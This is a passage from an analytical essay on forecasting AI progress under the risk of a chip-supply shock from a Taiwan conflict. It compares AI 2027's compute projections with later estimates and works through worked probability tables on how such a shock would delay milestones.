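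The higher figure, 3,000-fold growth, is hard to believe. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would mean a run of 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That would occupy about 120 million H100-equivalents for a year, or roughly a sixth of the world's compute at the end of 2029 if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. A run 125 times the size of Grok 4's is far more plausible, because it would need only about 5 million for a year. But even that figure is an estimate of what is feasible, not of what labs will choose to do.

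The same assessment includes four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Limited access to compute and a sharp drop in investment are among the possible causes of a stall. The assessment describes all four scenarios as plausible but gives no probabilities, so a forecaster can't take an allowance for a shock directly from them.

AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, multiplies a 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly gain in chip production. It has no term for a supply interruption. The table compares its projections with later estimates.

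| Quantity | AI 2027's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 16 million working, 20 million sold |
| Leading lab's compute in 2026 | 4 million on average | OpenAI had 1.7 million in December 2025 and was heading for about 7 million a year later |
| Leading lab's revenue in 2026 | $45 billion | Anthropic earned $33.3 billion in the first nine months |
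| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026 |

AI 2027 has done well on chips and money. It also predicted that the leading lab would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. But AI 2027's predictions for the size of training runs were far too high. According to Our World in Data, the largest estimated run as of December 2026 was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It was nearly twice the size of Grok 4's but less than a quarter of what AI 2027 had predicted for seven months earlier. A larger run may exist, because about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

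The most likely explanation is that labs used their compute differently than AI 2027 assumed. AI 2027 had 40% of the leading lab's compute going to training runs and only 5% or 6% to research experiments, but Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI's final runs took closer to 5% of its compute. A forecaster who tracked only the largest run might conclude that a chip shortage had already slowed the labs, even though their total compute was growing about as fast as expected.

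Growth could also slow after 2027 without any shock. *AI 2027* predicted that limits on wafer production would cut the yearly growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. With efficiency still improving 1.35-fold a year, the world would have about 370 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, instead of 506 million if the stock kept growing 2.25-fold a year. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Ben Thompson gives a reason to expect a similar slowdown. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, and most of the new capacity from its $52 billion to $56 billion budget for 2026 won't arrive until 2028 or 2029. A forecaster who ignored this could mistake such a slowdown for the effect of a shock.

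A forecast may already allow for a supply shock, in which case reducing it again would count the same risk twice. The Metaculus question *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) had an estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents, well below AI 2027's 100 million. Participants on the forecasting platform were predicting what would actually happen, so their answers should include any chance they saw of a war or blockade. However, the estimate is weak evidence because it came from only three people.

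### Adding a shock

If the chance of a shock is the same each year, the chance of at least one is:

chance of a shock within n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

If a supply shock has a 3% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%, over four years and about 26% over ten. Only a shock that comes before a milestone can delay it, so forecasts of distant milestones need a larger allowance.

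The forecaster then needs a range of shock sizes. The table divides shocks into three sizes, with invented probabilities. It converts lost production into delay using the two-year freeze in the previous section, which set a lab back 13 to 18 months, or roughly two-thirds of the length of the freeze.

| Shock | Chance, if a shock happens | Normal chip production lost | Delay to AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
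| Short blockade | 50% | 6 months | 4 months |
| Long blockade or limited damage | 30% | 18 months | 12 months |
| Destruction of Taiwan's fabs | 20% | 48 months | 32 months |

If a shock happens, the average delay is 12 months. With an 11% chance of a shock, the expected delay for a milestone four years away is about six weeks. That average describes the risk poorly, because the delay is usually zero and occasionally close to three years.

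Suppose that without a shock, a forecaster expects the milestone in 48 months, with a one-in-ten chance that it arrives before 36 months and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 60. The forecast follows a bell curve. Adding the shock gives:

| Point in the forecast | Without a shock | With a 3% yearly chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 48.0 months | 48.8 months | 0.8 months |
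| 90th percentile | 60.0 months | 62.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 95th percentile | 63.4 months | 67.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 99th percentile | 69.8 months | 83.6 months | 13.8 months |

The median moves by about three weeks because nothing changes in 89% of cases, and many of the delayed cases would have fallen in the later half of the forecast anyway. Even a 10% yearly chance of a shock would move the median by less than three months. The late tail contains few cases, so a small number of long delays can make up most of it. The chance that the milestone takes more than six years rises from 0.5% to 3%, and about 85% of those very late cases involve a shock.

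Whether to allow for a supply shock therefore depends on the decision the forecast is for. Someone who wants a single best-guess date can almost ignore a 3% risk, but a lab can't if it would go bankrupt should its next model come two years late.

The tail stands out less when the original forecast is very uncertain, because that forecast already includes many late cases without a shock. The two-thirds rule may also be too mild for the worst case. Over four years without new chips, old ones would start to fail, and TSMC's engineers might be unable to help build replacement fabs elsewhere.

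### Choosing the yearly probability

The 3% in the example is an assumption, not a published estimate. The People's Republic of China has not invaded or blockaded the main island of Taiwan in the 77 years since 1949. A standard rule for events that have never happened gives a crude starting estimate of 1 ÷ (77 + 2), or 1.3%, for the next year. China's armed forces are far stronger than they were for most of that period, so the true figure could be well above this, but the history makes it hard to justify 20% or 30% a year without specific evidence.

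In February 2023 William Burns, then the director of the CIA, said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had told the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this didn't mean he had decided to do so. People often treat 2027 as the expected date of an invasion. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, for example, asserts that forecasts put the start in that year. Readiness makes an invasion more feasible, and so more likely, but a forecaster can't derive a probability from the deadline alone.

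A forecaster who finds a published probability should check which event and period it covers. A question about an invasion may resolve yes only if troops land on the main island, so it would miss a blockade, which can stop chip exports without a landing. A question about any military clash would include small incidents that stop no exports. A 15% chance over five years is about 3.2% a year.

Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 2% yearly chance and a blockade without an invasion another 2%. If an invasion would stop chip exports 95% of the time and a blockade half of the time, the yearly chance of a shock is:

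2% × 0.95 + 2% × 0.5 = 2.9%

A forecast that also covers earthquakes, bans and the loss of a memory supplier would need a higher yearly chance of a shock but a much shorter average delay.

The probability of a shock should change as evidence arrives, though warning may come late. The forum post notes that predictions of Russia's February 2022 full-scale invasion of Ukraine first appeared in September 2021, and suggests that China could invade about six months after deciding to. Labs commit to data centres one to two years ahead. If the post is right, by the time a lab saw clear signs of war, it would already have made most of the commitments that a war would affect.

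### A simulation of war and AI timelines

The same post simulates how an invasion would affect the race between the two fictional labs in AI 2027, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. In May 2025, OpenBrain has almost nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031.

The post considers the destruction of Taiwan in March or November 2026. OpenBrain's flow of new chips then falls by a factor of 12 to 18, but the US government may give it its rivals' compute, which would multiply its stock of compute by 2.5. One version of the post's analysis assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the rate, while the other assumes that the rate is proportional to compute itself.

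In the square-root version, the US keeps its lead unless China steals OpenBrain's model. If it does, the lead shrinks to eight months with a November invasion and to three months with a March invasion. In the proportional version, a November invasion leaves the two labs level after 41 months, by which time each has performed about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The post concludes that a short lead would leave the US too little time to slow down and make its AI safe.

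Neither invasion happened, but the model still shows which assumptions matter. The most important is that only the US loses chips. According to the post, an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic production, but in its code OpenBrain's deliveries fall while DeepCent's grow as before. If DeepCent's deliveries also fell by a factor of 18, DeepCent would have done less than a quarter as much computing as OpenBrain after the same 41 months.

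The real effect on China would probably lie between these cases, because Chinese labs use both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the US to disruptions in the chip supply chain. A war would also stop most trade between the two countries, and each might attack the other's power grid and data centres. The simulation includes none of this, so it is stronger evidence that a war could change which country leads than that a war would favour China.

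### Could progress in AI make a shock more likely?

The calculation so far assumes that the chance of a shock doesn't depend on the speed of AI progress. Thompson argues that the two are linked. AI depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If the US were about to gain AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argues, destroying those factories would become China's best strategy. The Soviet Union had no such easy way to remove the US advantage when only the US had nuclear weapons.

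He therefore wants China to depend on TSMC too. He supports selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies have chips made at TSMC, but he would ban sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese fabs. Amodei opposes selling advanced chips to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

There are several reasons to doubt that a growing American lead would provoke China to attack. Destroying TSMC would leave the US with the chips it already has, and the US has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If the US already had AI that gave it a decisive advantage, an attack would come too late to remove that advantage and might start a war with a much stronger opponent. So China would have the most incentive to attack earlier, while it could still hope to stop the advantage from emerging,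 but its leaders couldn't be sure then that one would emerge. The measured gap of two to eight months between the best Chinese and American models doesn't look decisive. In a war with the US, China would also lose access to TSMC's chips and perhaps a tenth of its GDP.

Thompson's remedy is to let China buy chips from TSMC, which would give it a reason to protect the supply. But chips already delivered would keep working after an attack, so the more of them China had, the less it would lose by destroying the factories. Sales would reduce the incentive to attack only if China expected to need many more chips in future.

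The argument doesn't have to be certain to affect a forecast. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to take three years or five, depending on how fast AI progresses. The table compares a 3% yearly risk of a supply shock in both cases with a yearly risk of 6% when progress is fast and 1% when it is slow.

| Assumption | Shock before the milestone if progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall | Chance of reaching the milestone in three years |
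|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock possible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Risk unrelated to progress | 8.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Risk rises with progress | 16.9% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 41.5% |

The overall chance of a shock is about 11% in both of the last two rows, but linking the shock to progress nearly doubles the reduction in early arrivals. If Thompson is right, a forecaster who treats the risk as independent of progress will be too confident about both the earliest and the latest dates.

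### Investment and governments

A shock could also reduce the money available for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute for a current frontier run at about $500 million and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. It warns that companies may sharply cut this spending if earlier investments fail to bring in revenue. A war would make such cuts more likely by making lenders more cautious and leaving customers with less to spend. But labs with working chips and secure contracts could profit from the scarcity. Investment would probably fall less after the loss of a memory supplier than after a war.

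Causes of delay can overlap, so a forecaster can't always add them together. If an investment slump had already cut chip orders from 100 units to 50, an accident that limited factories to 60 would have no further effect. The same applies to a deliberate slowdown. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for labs to adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If such a limit would have held a lab back for a year anyway, a one-year shock at the same time might add little delay.

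Governments could shorten the delay by concentrating compute in one project. The forum post assumes a 2.5-fold increase, which is arithmetically possible, since the five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone in December 2025. But that increase would make up for only about eight months of OpenAI's usual growth.

The project would also have to combine Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips that run different software, and the labs that gave up their compute would stop making their own discoveries. A government at war might want the chips for intelligence or weapons work rather than for training a better general model. Public money could help build fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan, but those would take years to start producing chips. If government control seemed likely, a forecaster could reasonably subtract several months from the delay to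 a single leading project, but little or nothing from the delay to the whole field.
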